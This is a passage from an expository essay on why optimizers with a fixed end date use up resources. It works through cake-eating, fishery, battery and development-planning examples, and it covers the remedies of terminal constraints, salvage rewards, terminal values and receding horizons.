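# Why optimizers with a fixed end date use up resources, and what can be done about it

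## What a fixed end date does to a resource

Many decisions about a resource are based only on results up to a fixed date. A tenant farms land until the lease runs out, a minister plans for one term of office, and a trading program maximizes its profit up to the end of the year. If the planner gives no value to what remains on that date, the best plan leaves nothing that could have been put to good use earlier. Economists teach this effect through the cake-eating problem. Control engineers encounter it when they steer a machine over a fixed period, and AI researchers encounter it when they train programs on tasks of fixed length. The effect comes from the total being maximized, so a kind planner and a selfish one who maximize the same total up to the same date will choose the same plan.

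The objective is the quantity the planner tries to maximize, usually a sum of utilities, where utility is a number for how good one period's consumption is. The horizon is the last date the objective counts, and everything after it has weight zero. A finite-horizon optimizer is a person, program or AI system that chooses actions to maximize a total up to a fixed horizon. The discount factor, β, is at most 1 and multiplies utility once for each further period of delay, so with β = 0.9 a unit of utility three periods away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. The value function gives the highest total still obtainable from a given stock, assuming every later choice is also the best available. Horizons and discount factors are easy to confuse because both reduce the weight given to the future, but they affect a resource differently.

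### The cake, solved from the last period

*The Cake-Eating Problem* (Schmidheiny and Wälti, 2002), an exercise for students in Bern, describes a girl with a cake that will keep for ten days. She must decide how much to eat each day. Each mouthful she eats in a day pleases her less than the one before, a property economists call strictly concave utility. The cake does not regrow, so she starts each day with what she left the day before. The example is simplified, but Schmidheiny and Wälti point out that the Ramsey model of economic growth, in which a society divides its output between consumption and investment, reduces in principle to the same problem.

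The usual solution starts at the end and works back. Write Vₙ(x) for the value function when n periods remain and x units of cake are on the plate. When no periods remain, nothing counts any more:

V₀(x) = 0 for every x.

A whole cake and a crumb have the same value at that point, namely none. Now step back to the last day. A unit eaten adds some utility, and a unit saved adds V₀, which is nothing. So the girl eats whatever is there, and V₁(x) = u(x). For each earlier day the choice balances today's utility against the value of what she carries over:

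Vₙ(x) = the maximum, over c between 0 and x, of u(c) + β·Vₙ₋₁(x − c).

Economists call this the Bellman equation. *Finite-Horizon Deterministic Dynamic Programming* (Whelan, 2025) works through the steps for logarithmic utility, u(c) = log c. With two days left, the girl maximizes log c + β·log(x − c). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c = β/(x − c), so c = x/(1 + β). With three days left, the same steps give x/(1 + β + β²), and with n days left she eats the share 1/(1 + β + … + βⁿ⁻¹) of whatever remains. At β = 0.9, that share is 15.4% with ten days to go, 24.4% with five, 52.6% with two and 100% on the last day. Because each day's value function depends on the next day's, the zero in V₀ affects how much she eats even on the first day.

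A second route to the answer shows more clearly what the end date contributes. On the best path, moving a crumb from one day to the next cannot raise the total, so the marginal utility of today's last crumb must equal β times the marginal utility of tomorrow's. This is the Euler equation, and for logarithmic utility it says that each day's portion is β times the portion of the day before. It fixes the ratio between neighbouring days and says nothing about the level. With a cake of 100 units and β = 0.9, a girl who starts with 7.7 units and cuts her portion by a tenth each day satisfies the equation on all the days it links, and finishes with half the cake uneaten. Only the requirement that nothing be left singles out one path among all those with the right ratio. For a cake of W units and T periods, numbered from 0, that path is

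cₜ = βᵗ · W(1 − β)/(1 − βᵀ).

The lecture notes *Constrained Optimization* compute the case W = 100, T = 10 and β = 0.9. The portions fall from 15.35 units on the first day to 5.95 on the last. A general-purpose numerical optimizer gets within about 0.02 units of each portion without using the formula.

Without discounting (β = 1), the best plan for any strictly concave utility is to eat ten units a day for ten days. If two days' portions differed, moving a little from the larger to the smaller would raise total utility. With linear utility, where each unit eaten adds the same amount, all plans that finish the cake by the last day are equally good, and any plan that leaves some uneaten is worse.

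### The condition at the horizon

Optimal control theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time, has a general statement of what must hold on the last date. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, derives it for a range of cases. The derivation uses a shadow price: the amount by which the total would rise if the planner had one more unit of the stock at a given moment. Let x be the stock left at the horizon and λ its shadow price there. If the stock cannot fall below zero, the best plan satisfies

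x ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, and x·λ = 0.

Because the product of λ and x is zero, at least one of them must be zero. (Woodward gives λ the opposite sign in this case, but the product is still zero.) In the cake example with β = 0.9, one more unit on the last day would add about 0.065 to the discounted total, so λ is positive and x must be zero. Suppose instead that the girl gets nothing from eating more than eight units a day. She then eats 80 units in ten days, 20 remain, and λ is zero because she has no use for more. A stock can therefore end above zero, but only if the leftover had no further use before the horizon.

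The shadow price here is the value of an extra unit *for use up to the horizon*. The value of a unit *kept past* the horizon is the slope of V₀, which is zero whether or not the cake is scarce. The two are easy to confuse because both are marginal values of the same stock on the same date. The resource is used up exactly when the shadow price is positive while the value of keeping a unit past the horizon is zero.

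### A horizon is not a discount factor

Removing the end date for the same eater, with β still at 0.9, shows how much of this is due to the horizon. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* solves this version for a family of utility functions whose limiting case is the logarithm. The best rule is to eat a fixed share of what remains in every period. For logarithmic utility, that share is 1 − β, which is a tenth here.

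| Amount eaten | Ten periods, β = 1 | Ten periods, β = 0.9 | No horizon, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Period 2 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Period 5 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Period 10 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Left after period 10 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |

In both columns with β = 0.9, discounting makes each portion nine tenths of the one before. The horizon multiplies every portion by 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), about 1.54, so the eater with an end date takes 54% more in each period. The extra adds up to the 34.9 units that the other eater still has. The column without discounting shows a perfectly patient eater, who values utility on the tenth day as much as utility on the first, and she finishes the cake as well. More patience changes when she eats the cake, but still leaves none after the horizon.

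Discounting is not harmless to a cake, of course. The eater with no horizon has 12 units left after twenty periods and about half a unit after fifty. But the stock only shrinks towards zero, and there is no date on which it is gone. (An eater with neither a horizon nor a discount factor below 1 has no best plan at all, a difficulty that planning without a known end date has to face.)

A distant end date also has little effect on early behaviour. The optimizer uses 15.4 units in the first period of a ten-period plan, 11.4 with twenty periods and 10.05 with fifty, compared with 10 when there is no end date. Someone who saw only the start of the fifty-period plan could hardly tell whether it had an end date. Whelan similarly concludes that a model of household saving in which people live forever may do tolerably well for most of a life but will do badly for its final years.

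### A fishery, kept whole until the last year

A cake cannot repay the person who leaves it alone. Fish can, and this changes the pattern completely.

Suppose a fishery has a stock of 100 units. Each year the fleet makes its catch, and the remaining stock grows by 25% before the next season, up to a ceiling of 100. Utility equals the total catch over ten years, with no discounting. In the tenth year the fleet takes all 100 units, because fish left after that add nothing to utility. In the ninth year, a unit caught adds 1 to the total, while a unit left in the water can become 1.25 units to catch in the tenth. The fleet therefore catches 20 units and leaves 80, which is just enough for the stock to grow back to 100. Leaving more would add nothing to the next catch. The same comparison holds in every earlier year, so the best plan is to catch 20 units a year for nine years and 100 in the last,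 for a total of 280.

A fleet that also took 20 units in the tenth year would catch 200 in total and leave 80, which would grow back to 100 by the next season. Taking the whole stock in the final year adds 80 units to the catch within the horizon but loses 20 units in every year after it. Four years past the horizon, the losses equal the gain, and each later year adds to the net loss. The objective includes none of these losses because they fall after the end date.

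The cake shrinks steadily from the first day, but the fishery looks well conserved for nine years, with the stock returning to its ceiling every season and a catch that could continue indefinitely. An inspector with nine years of records could not distinguish this fleet from one that meant to fish forever. The fleet was holding back to enlarge the last harvest, since fish left in the water grew by 25% a year. Lahiri (2025) proves a similar result for a cake in *A Deterministic and Linear Model of Dynamic Optimization*. When holding cake adds to the total in every period up to one date and subtracts from it in every period from some later date on, every optimal plan keeps the cake whole until the first date and has none left by the second.

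The crash happens in a single year because utility is assumed to equal the catch. If utility is instead the logarithm of the catch, the fleet prefers several good years to one enormous one. The best plan then takes 20 a year for six years, followed by 25, 31, 39 and 49, so the rundown begins four years before the horizon and again leaves nothing. Economists and engineers call both cases an end effect, meaning a change in behaviour near the horizon that arises only because what happens afterwards does not count.

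Discounting, too, acts differently on a stock that regrows. If utility is again equal to the catch and β = 0.9, a fish left in the water for a year is worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 fish caught today, so it is still better to leave it. The ten-year plan does not change, and a fleet with the same β and no horizon goes on taking 20 a year forever. Discounting alone empties this fishery only if β is below 0.8, where growth no longer makes up for the delay, and then the fleet catches everything in the first year. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25%, the growth rate of the fish. Resource economists have long compared interest and growth in this way. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, studies the case where the benefit from fishing is not simply proportional to the catch, and finds that an interest rate above the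 species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. In the simple fishery, a fixed end date leads the fleet to catch every fish by that date, however patient the fleet is.

### Investment stops before the horizon

Leaving fish in the water is a kind of investment, as are building things, repairing them and training people. Each gives up something now for benefits later. A finite-horizon optimizer counts everything it gives up, but only the benefits that arrive before its end date.

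Suppose the fleet can build a hatchery by giving up 10 units of catch, and the hatchery then adds 3 units to the catch in each of the next thirty years. If the chance comes in year six, four more years count, so the hatchery brings in 12 units and the fleet builds it. If the chance comes in year seven, only three more years count. The hatchery then brings in 9 units, less than the 10 given up, so the fleet turns it down even though it would add 90 units over its working life.

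The more slowly an asset yields returns, the earlier investment in it stops. Fish left in the sea yield a return within a year, so the fleet keeps leaving them until the ninth season. It builds its last hatchery in year six. A planner with ten years to go never plants a wood that takes thirty years to mature. None of this requires impatience. A fleet with β = 0.9 and no end date values the hatchery's thirty years of extra catch at about 26 units, counted from the year of building, and would build it in year seven as readily as in year one.

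Here the planner fails to make something that could have served later, whereas in the cake example the planner uses it up. This failure is harder to see from outside because no existing stock shrinks. For example, someone who guards against the end effect by counting fish would not notice that nobody had built a hatchery.

### When something is left anyway

Finite-horizon optimizers sometimes leave some of a resource unused. The terminal condition allows this when taking one more unit would have brought no net gain. The most common reason is the cost of harvesting. For example, the last fish in a bay are hard to find, so catching them can cost more than they sell for.

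*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) analyses a fishery with a price for the catch and a cost of effort. The horizon is finite with no payoff after it, so here too the value function after the last step is zero for every level of the stock. For a single operator who controls all the fishing, Danassis and colleagues derive a condition for the optimal catch in any year before the last: the price of one more fish, minus the cost of catching it, equals the discounted value of the stock that this fish would have become. In the last year that discounted value is zero, so the operator fishes until the cost of one more fish has risen to its price, or until the fleet reaches the model's cap on effort. The equations generally have no neat solution. Partly for this reason, Danassis and colleagues go on to model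 the fishers as reinforcement-learning agents, programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they observe. The zero affects these agents even though they don't solve the equations, because they receive no reward after the last step.

Suppose fish in the small fishery sell for 1 a unit, and catching one more unit costs 20/x when x units are left. The cost is 0.20 at a stock of 100 and 0.50 at 40, and it equals the price at 20. The first nine years go as before. In the tenth, the fleet fishes the stock down from 100 to 20 and stops, because catching another unit would cost more than it sells for. *Playing games against nature* (Ermon, Conrad and colleagues, 2012), a study of the Pacific halibut fishery, calls this stock the zero profit level.

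So 20 units survive, and at 25% a year they need eight years to get back to the ceiling. Recovery isn't guaranteed, though, because the remainder depends on the price of fish and the cost of catching them, not on how many fish the population needs to recover. If the price doubles, or better sonar halves the cost, only 10 units remain. An optimizer therefore leaves less of the resource as it becomes more capable, in the sense of being able to extract it at lower cost.

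Researchers have proposed five answers. A terminal constraint requires at least a stated stock to remain at the horizon. A terminal value adds to the objective a function that scores the state left at the horizon. The simplest is a salvage reward, a fixed payment for each unit left. With a receding horizon, the planner looks N periods ahead, carries out the first step and then repeats the process, so the end date keeps moving forward. A planner can also work without a known end date, by assuming either an infinite future or an end that could come in any period. Finally, some researchers would keep the fixed date because an AI system whose objective covers nothing after Friday has less reason to make large plans, and they accept some neglect in exchange for that limit.

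## Requiring a minimum stock at the end

A terminal constraint rules out every plan that ends with less than a required stock, S, without changing the objective. The eater of the cake still gets nothing from those S units and keeps them only because the constraint requires it.

### The development planners' case

Much of the argument over this device dates from the 1960s, when governments in India, Pakistan and elsewhere were drawing up national investment plans. Planners had to decide how much of each year's output a poor country should consume and how much it should invest in machines and dams that would raise later output. The Indian economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty accepted that a nation has no last year, so its planning horizon should in theory be infinite, but he recommended a finite one for practical work. According to Dutta (1991), in *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*,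 he reasoned that planners know little about the technology and tastes of the distant future, and that there were also political reasons to choose a nearer date. He therefore considered a finite plan with a provision for final capital "the most acceptable" approach. Groth (2017), in a set of lecture notes titled *Optimal Capital Accumulation*, still calls the finite horizon the realistic case for many planners because they lack the same information.

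Mathematics also favored planning over a finite period. Mild assumptions guarantee that a best finite plan exists, but over an infinite future many plans can have infinite total utility, so comparing totals no longer ranks them. Bandyopadhyay (1975), in *A Study on the Problem of Optimum Economic Growth*, describes the finite plan with a required final stock as a surrogate for the infinite one. The requirement leaves capital for consumption after the horizon, and the planner doesn't have to forecast the next century.

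Outsiders can also check a required stock. Few of them can tell whether a ministry's utility function gives proper weight to the future, but anyone with access to the accounts can compare a capital target with the capital in place. In the fishery, an inspector who could learn nothing from the first nine years of catches can count the fish after the tenth year and compare the count with S. Outsiders can also test a target before the plan begins. In *A Comparison of Calculations of Investment and Savings Requirements*, Eckaus and Parikh took targets that India's Planning Commission had prepared for the Fourth Five Year Plan and used a model built at MIT to calculate how much investment and saving they would require.

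### Choosing S means choosing the plan

If an eater has a cake of 100 units and ten days, does not discount the future, and must leave at least S units at the end, her best plan is to eat (100 − S)/10 units a day. That is 10 units a day if S is 0, 5 if S is 50, and nothing if S is 100. The plan is the same for any strictly concave utility function, so in this example S alone determines how much she eats each day.

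Discounting changes the shape of the plan, but the plan still depends on S in the same way. At β = 0.9, every portion of the original plan is multiplied by (100 − S)/100, so a requirement of 50 units lowers the first day's portion from 15.4 to 7.7. The eater with no horizon has 34.9 units left after ten days. If the rule requires exactly that amount, the finite-horizon eater takes 10 units on the first day, 9 on the second, and continues to eat the same portions as the eater with no horizon until the end date. The right terminal constraint can therefore remove the whole end effect. But the figure of 34.9 comes from solving the problem without an end date, which the planner adopted a finite horizon to avoid.

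Chakravarty (1960) saw this difficulty before he recommended requiring a minimum final stock. In *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, he points out that a finite plan depends crucially on its length and on the value the planner attaches to the final capital, and that this value is meaningless unless the planner considers what happens after the end date. Dutta agrees that there is no logical way to pick the best horizon without going back to the infinite-horizon problem.

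Kenneth Arrow called the choice arbitrary for a different reason. He had proved in his work on voting that no procedure satisfying a few reasonable conditions can always turn individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society. According to Bandyopadhyay, Arrow concluded that any choice of horizon and final stock is bound to be arbitrary, because citizens who disagree about saving have no complete common ranking to derive it from. The objection applies equally to a social discount rate, or to any other number that represents a society's preferences about the future.

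### Investment in the final year

If a factory built this year produces only from next year, investment in the final year of a planning model adds nothing to output within the plan. Most planners dealt with this by assuming that investment in the final year was some function of output in that year. In *Terminal-Year Investment in Finite-Horizon Planning Models*, Porter (1970) argues that the functions they assumed were varied and arbitrary, and that generally acceptable criteria do little to narrow the choice. Porter also argues that the choice strongly affected the figures for the final year and whether the whole plan appeared feasible.

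Whether a plan is feasible can depend on the function. Suppose output in the final year is 100, each extra unit of yearly output takes 3 units of investment, and the country can save at most 18. A planner who wants output to grow by 5% after the horizon must invest 15, so the plan looks feasible. Another planner may agree about every fact up to the horizon but want 7% growth, which requires investing 21. The same plan then needs foreign aid or a cut in consumption.

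Modellers can have the computer calculate S. A sample program from GAMS, which makes optimization software, first solves a savings problem with a guessed final capital stock. It then multiplies capital in the last period by that period's growth in output, uses the product as the new requirement and solves the problem again. This bases S on the economy in the model instead of on a round number. The method still assumes that capital should keep pace with output as the plan ends, so Porter's complaint still applies, though less strongly.

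### Chakravarty's calculations and Maneschi's reversal

An arbitrary final stock would do little harm if it hardly affected the early years of the plan. Chakravarty tested this in 1962 with a simple model. Output is proportional to capital, and the plan must end with the initial capital multiplied by e^(gT), where T is the length of the plan and g is the required growth rate. Bandyopadhyay reports that the best consumption paths barely changed across a wide range of final stocks. Without discounting, they did change with the length of the plan. Andrea Maneschi reworked the model in 1966 and found that the final stock made little difference only when g was so low that the country ran its capital down drastically towards the end. When he restricted g to values at which investment at the end was not negative, consumption did depend on the required stock.

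Both findings follow from how much a requirement reduces consumption. Let b be yearly output per unit of capital, which is also the rate at which capital grows if nobody consumes anything. To end with e^(gT) units of capital for each unit it starts with, the country can set aside e^(−(b−g)T) of each unit on the first day and let that grow at the rate b. It can use the rest for consumption, so the requirement lowers consumption in every year by the fraction e^(−(b−g)T).

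This example assumes b = 1/3, a plan of twenty years, no discounting, and a utility function for which a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by 0.6%. Raising g from zero to 10% multiplies the required stock by more than seven but lowers consumption by less than 1%, while lengthening the plan to thirty years cuts the first year's consumption by about nine tenths. These results match Chakravarty's pattern. But in this economy investment at the end is negative unless g is at least about 29%, and raising g from 29% to 30% lowers consumption by 16% in every year. So the required final stock has little effect on the early years only while it is small compared with what the economy could have built up.

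Maneschi found that the early decisions in finite plans generally change with the end date. Because that date is arbitrary, such plans lead to inconsistent decisions, so he held that only an infinite horizon could justify a calculation of the best saving rate. In the example just given, avoiding this sensitivity would require a discount rate of more than 13% a year. Bandyopadhyay declined to say that either man was right, because any statement about sensitivity assumes a range for the parameters. Dutta argues that Chakravarty, Maneschi and Amartya Sen, who had published on the rate of saving in 1961, could not settle a general question because they all relied on computed examples.

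### What Brock and Mitra proved

William Brock gave the general answer in 1971, and Tapan Mitra proved it under weaker assumptions in 1983. Their theorem covers an economy with a single good, strictly concave utility and no increasing returns, meaning that extra input never becomes more productive as its quantity grows. "Investment" means whatever the planner carries into the next period. Dutta states the result and gives the following intuition for it.

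A higher required final stock raises investment in every period or leaves it unchanged. The higher requirement makes an extra unit of capital more valuable at each earlier date but doesn't change the benefit of consuming that unit immediately, so there is more reason to save.

Lengthening the horizon has the same effect as requiring a minimum final stock. An eleven-year plan with no required final stock must still leave some stock at the end of year ten to allow consumption in year eleven. Its first ten years therefore amount to a ten-year plan with a positive final stock, and investment in each of those years is at least as high as in a ten-year plan with no requirement.

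Investment in any given year thus rises as the horizon lengthens, but the initial stock and the technology cap what anyone can carry over, so investment approaches a limit. Any two long enough plans will therefore make nearly the same choices in, say, their first three years. The same holds if the plans must end with a minimum stock, for minimums from zero up to some positive level. Investment under such a plan lies between that of a plan of the same length with no requirement and that of a longer plan with no requirement. As the horizons lengthen, those two plans converge, so the plan between them converges to the same choices.

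The fishery with logarithmic utility is a small example of this. The table shows how many units are left in the water after each year's catch.

| After the catch in | Ten years, S = 0 | Ten years, S = 40 | Ten years, S = 80 | Twelve years, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Year 7 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Year 8 | 62.5 | 75.2 | 80 | 80 |
| Year 9 | 39.1 | 63 | 80 | 75 |
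| Year 10 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 62.5 |

The four plans are identical for the first six years, so a minister who cares only about this year's catch need not argue about S, the minimum final stock. But S determines how much is left for the people who fish in year eleven, which ranges from nothing to 80 units across the plans. The theorem shows that an arbitrary choice of S matters little early in the plan, but it does not protect the stock near the end date.

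The result also doesn't tell a planner how long a plan has to be. Dutta notes that no general rate of convergence is known and that any such rate probably depends heavily on the model. He remarks that the result would have little practical use if the early choices settled down only for plans of three million periods. Slow growth alone can make a plan too short. If the fish grew by 2% a year instead of 25%, the fleet would begin running down the stock about fifty years before the horizon. The end effect would then cover every year of a ten-year plan, and requiring 40 units at the end would lower the first catch from 10 units to about 6.7.

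The cake is the limiting case, with no growth. The theorem still applies, but it isn't useful here. Without discounting, the first day's portion over ten days is 10 units if S is 0 and 5 units if S is 50. Over a thousand days, the portions are 0.1 and 0.05. They converge because both approach zero, but never eating is not a best plan over any horizon. Brock and Mitra showed that finite plans converge to the best infinite plan when the economy has one, but the undiscounted cake has no such plan. An infinite plan is best in this sense if no rival's running total stays ahead of its own in the long run.

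With several goods, even early choices may not converge as the horizon lengthens. Dutta constructs an economy in which the planner can turn either of two goods into the other at the start but never again. The first good gives utility only in odd years and the second only in even years, and consumption counts for slightly more each year. The planner therefore consumes everything in the final year, and converts the whole initial stock into the first good if that year is odd or the second if it is even. Moving the horizon by one year reverses this first decision, however long the plan. *Sensitivity of optimal paths with respect to horizon length* shows that early choices do converge in economies with several goods if the required final stock is sustainable and the objective satisfies a continuity requirement, which excludes objectives like Dutta's, where it is always better to wait.

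Dutta proves a weaker result for several goods. If technology and tastes settle down over time and the economy is productive enough, lengthening an already long plan hardly changes average utility per period. But an average over a long period barely reflects what happens at the end. In the fishery where utility equals the catch, a fleet that takes every fish in year 100 averages 20.8 units a year, compared with 20 for a fleet that leaves 80 units.

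### Minimal compliance

If the final stock x must be at least S, the condition x·λ = 0, where λ is the shadow price of the final stock, becomes (x − S)·λ = 0. The optimizer therefore leaves exactly S whenever another unit would still be useful before the horizon. In the fishery with harvesting costs, the fleet stops at 20 units without any requirement, so requiring 15 changes nothing and requiring 30 leaves 30. The requirement gives the optimizer no reason to leave more than S, even when leaving one more unit would sacrifice little today and greatly benefit whoever comes next.

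Programs that schedule a grid battery, for example, often plan only until midnight and require the battery to end the day as full as it began. Suppose the battery can hold 100 megawatt-hours, begins half full, and can buy or sell any amount in the last hour at €20 per megawatt-hour, without losses. Without the requirement, the program empties the battery by midnight because its objective gives leftover energy no value. With the requirement, it keeps 50 megawatt-hours. If power costs €120 the next morning, keeping 50 gains €5,000 compared with selling at €20, and filling the battery would have gained another €5,000. If a windy night lowers the morning price to €5, keeping 50 loses €750. The program keeps 50 in both cases because its objective does not include the morning price.

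The operator can use the same calculation to check S. Keeping one more megawatt-hour loses €20 of revenue, which is the shadow price of the requirement. S is too low if she expects a morning price well above €20, and too high if she expects one well below it. Comparing a terminal constraint's shadow price with an estimate of the stock's later value makes the choice of S less arbitrary, though that estimate has to come from beyond the horizon.

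An optimizer that does only the minimum the rule requires will also neglect anything the rule does not list. A fleet that must leave 80 units of fish will still turn down the hatchery in year seven, and it will stop repairing its boats as the end date approaches. Adding boats and hatcheries to the rule protects them, but each item needs its own minimum, and the optimizer will cut back on anything still unlisted, such as training new crews.

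Debts matter as much as assets, because a country can meet a target for its final capital stock by borrowing abroad and leaving the loans to the people who inherit the factories. A rule on capital alone would treat two countries with the same factories as having provided equally well for the future, even if one of them owed the full cost of building them. *Perspective Planning for Self-Assured Growth*, an article in the *Pakistan Development Review*, examines the foreign debt that Pakistan's plan for 1965 to 1985 would leave at its end, and argues that planners should justify leaving so much debt.

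## Paying the optimizer for what it leaves

The program that schedules the grid battery kept 50 megawatt-hours at midnight whether power would cost €120 or €5 the next morning. A terminal value, which is a score for whatever is left, makes the program account for that later price. The program fills the battery if each megawatt-hour left adds €120 to the score, and sells everything at €20 if each adds only €5. Nobody has to choose the final stock, because the program finds it by comparing the score for leftover energy with what the same energy would earn before the horizon.

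### When the score is exactly right

Let V(x) be the highest total obtainable from a cake of x units when there is no end date. With β below 1, it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(x) = the maximum, over c between 0 and x, of u(c) + β·V(x − c).

The ten-day plan started from V₀(x) = 0. If it starts from V₀ = V instead, the eater with one day left maximizes u(c) + β·V(x − c). An eater with no end date maximizes the same expression, so both take the same portion, and the highest total with one day left, V₁(x), equals V(x). Because V₁ = V, the eater with two days left also maximizes this expression, and the same step works for any number of days. A finite plan with this terminal value is therefore identical to the opening of the plan without an end date, even if it lasts only one day.

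The proof also applies to resources other than cake. For a fishery, the stock after a season's growth replaces x − c, and x can be a list of fish, boats, hatcheries and debts. A terminal constraint needs a separate minimum for each item, while a value function covers them all together. If the value function includes the 27 years of extra catch from a hatchery after the horizon, the fleet builds the hatchery even in year seven.

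But finding V, like finding the right required stock, means solving the problem without an end date. In practice planners approximate V, so they need to know which errors do the most damage.

### A weight or a price for leftovers

Suppose the eater has logarithmic utility, does not discount, and receives a terminal value of φ·log s, where s is the stock left and φ is a weight that the designer chooses. With n days to go and x units on the plate, she maximizes the sum of log c over the n days plus φ·log s. On the best plan she gains nothing by moving a crumb from one use to another, so the marginal utility of each portion, 1/c, equals the marginal value of the leftovers, φ/s. All portions are therefore equal, and s = φc. Since n portions and the leftovers make up the whole cake,

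c = x/(n + φ) and s = φx/(n + φ).

With 100 units and ten days, she eats 6.7 units a day and leaves 33.3 if φ = 5, and eats 5 units a day and leaves 50 if φ = 10. She would eat the same amount on each of the ten days if she planned for φ extra days with no terminal value, so φ can be read as the number of extra days she plans for, or the number of later eaters who matter as much as she does.

With discounting, and with φ measured against utility on the last day, the share she eats is

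1/(1 + β + … + βⁿ⁻¹ + βⁿ⁻¹φ).

If φ = β/(1 − β), the last term equals βⁿ + βⁿ⁺¹ + … , the part of the infinite series that the horizon cut off. The denominator is then 1/(1 − β) for every n, and she eats a share 1 − β of the remaining cake each day. At β = 0.9, φ is 9, and her portions match those of the eater with no horizon. A requirement to leave 34.9 units had the same effect, but only for a cake of 100 units and a plan of ten days, whereas φ = 9 is correct for a cake of any size and any number of days.

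With a salvage reward of p per unit and no discounting, she eats each day until the marginal utility of eating more falls to p, so she eats 1/p units a day if the cake is large enough. At p = 0.1 she eats 10 units a day and leaves nothing. At p = 0.2 she eats 5 and leaves 50. A reward of 0.2 is also the shadow price of a requirement to leave 50 units, so the reward and the requirement lead to the same plan. They lead to different plans if the cake is larger or smaller than the designer expected.

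| Units left after ten days, by size of cake | Requirement of 50 | Salvage reward, p = 0.2 | Terminal value, φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 100 |

If the cake is larger or smaller than expected, the eater absorbs the whole difference under the requirement. Under the fixed price, her ten portions stay at 5 units whatever the size of the cake, so whoever comes after her absorbs the difference. The logarithmic terminal value divides both gains and losses between them.

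### Why a flat price can fail

In the fishery where utility equals the catch, a fish caught in year ten adds 1 to the total and a fish left in the water adds p. The fleet takes all 100 units if p is 0.99 and leaves them all if p is 1.01. This 2% change in p moves the final stock from zero to its maximum, and no value of p gives the fleet a reason to stop at 80. Leaving all 100 is wasteful, because 80 units would grow back to 100 by the next season.

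A terminal value of φ·log s works much better here. The fleet keeps fishing as long as another fish adds more to the catch than it takes from the terminal value, so it stops when φ/s = 1 and leaves φ units. A designer who wants 80 units sets φ to 80, and a 10% error in φ leaves 72 or 88. The marginal payment falls as the remaining stock grows, so it equals the value of a caught fish at exactly one stock level. A flat price doesn't single out a stock level in this way, because both the price and the value of a caught fish are constant.

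Curvature anywhere in the problem helps a flat price preserve part of the resource. In the cake example, the curvature came from the eater's utility, so a flat price could get the eater to leave exactly 50 units. In the fishery with harvesting costs of 20/x, the fleet stops when 1 − 20/x equals the price p, so it leaves 40 units at a price of 0.5 and 80 at a price of 0.75.

Ideally, the reward curve reflects how useful the leftovers are. For a fleet with β = 0.9 and no horizon, each of the first 80 units left in the water is worth at least 1.125 units of catch today, and any unit beyond 80 is worth nothing. A designer can copy this with a salvage reward of 1.125 per unit for the first 80 units, and the fleet then leaves exactly 80. A logarithmic reward is convenient, but it doesn't ensure that much is left. Its slope grows without limit as the stock approaches zero, so the eater always leaves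 something, but with φ = 0.1 she leaves only 1 of her 100 units.

### Estimating what the leftovers are worth

One way to approximate V is to make the plan longer than necessary and carry out only the first part. If the eater with β = 0.9 plans for twenty days and follows the plan for ten, she leaves 25.9 units. If she plans for thirty days and follows the plan for ten, she leaves 32.0, close to the 34.9 she would leave with no end date. Hydropower planners commonly add several years to the end of a study and discard the results for those years, so that the simulated reservoirs drain in a period that nobody will act on.

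They also use future-cost functions, which give, for each reservoir level, the expected cost of fuel and power shortages after the plan ends. Water costs nothing to run through a turbine, so without such a function the cheapest plan is to drain the reservoir before buying any fuel. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water and each unit generates one megawatt-hour. In the coming dry season, the first 40 units would prevent power cuts that cost €300 per megawatt-hour, the next 40 would replace gas-fired power at €80, and the last 20 would spill over the dam. If power costs €60 today, the operator uses 20 units and keeps 80. If it costs €100, she uses 60 and keeps 40. The terminal value is curved because additional water goes to less valuable uses.

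*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (Jiang and Powell, 2014) describes a way to set the terminal value without a separate forecast. Jiang and Powell study a New York battery that can store 6 megawatt-hours and charge or discharge at 1 megawatt. Its operator submits a buying price and a selling price an hour ahead, without knowing how full the battery will be when they take effect. An operator would probably plan one day at a time and use the same policy every day. With a terminal value of zero, each day's plan would end in what they call a forced "sell-off". They suggest first solving the one-day problem with a terminal value of zero, then solving it again with the value function from the start of the day as the terminal value. The operator repeats this until the policy stops changing.

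In the cake example, each repetition has the same effect as ten extra days, so the leftovers rise from 0 to 25.9 and then to 32.0. In the fishery where utility equals the catch, the fleet leaves 80 units after one repetition. Further repetitions each add another 200 units to the total but don't change the plan. For this reason, Jiang and Powell tell the operator to check for convergence in the policies rather than the value functions.

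Their evidence for the procedure is thin. They report that an informal implementation stopped the battery from emptying at the end of the day, but they set the terminal value to zero in their main experiments. In those experiments, a policy trained on 2011 prices earned about $76,500 on 2012 prices, compared with about $52,400 for the best of several simple trading rules. The comparison shows that valuing stored energy within a day is profitable, but not what energy carried over to the next morning would have earned, because the battery began every simulated day empty and ended most of them empty too. Jiang and Powell also suggest the simpler remedy of ending the plan at an hour when the battery would be nearly empty anyway, such as just after a period of high prices.

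How accurate does the approximation have to be? Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, answer this for a class of problems in which a controller steers a system back to a steady state and pays for both distance and effort. The controller uses a receding horizon. In place of the true value function, Kunisch and Pfeiffer use a Taylor polynomial of order k, an approximation that is accurate close to the steady state. They prove that the resulting control differs from the best one by at most a constant times

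e^(−r(T − τ) − rkT) · dᵏ.

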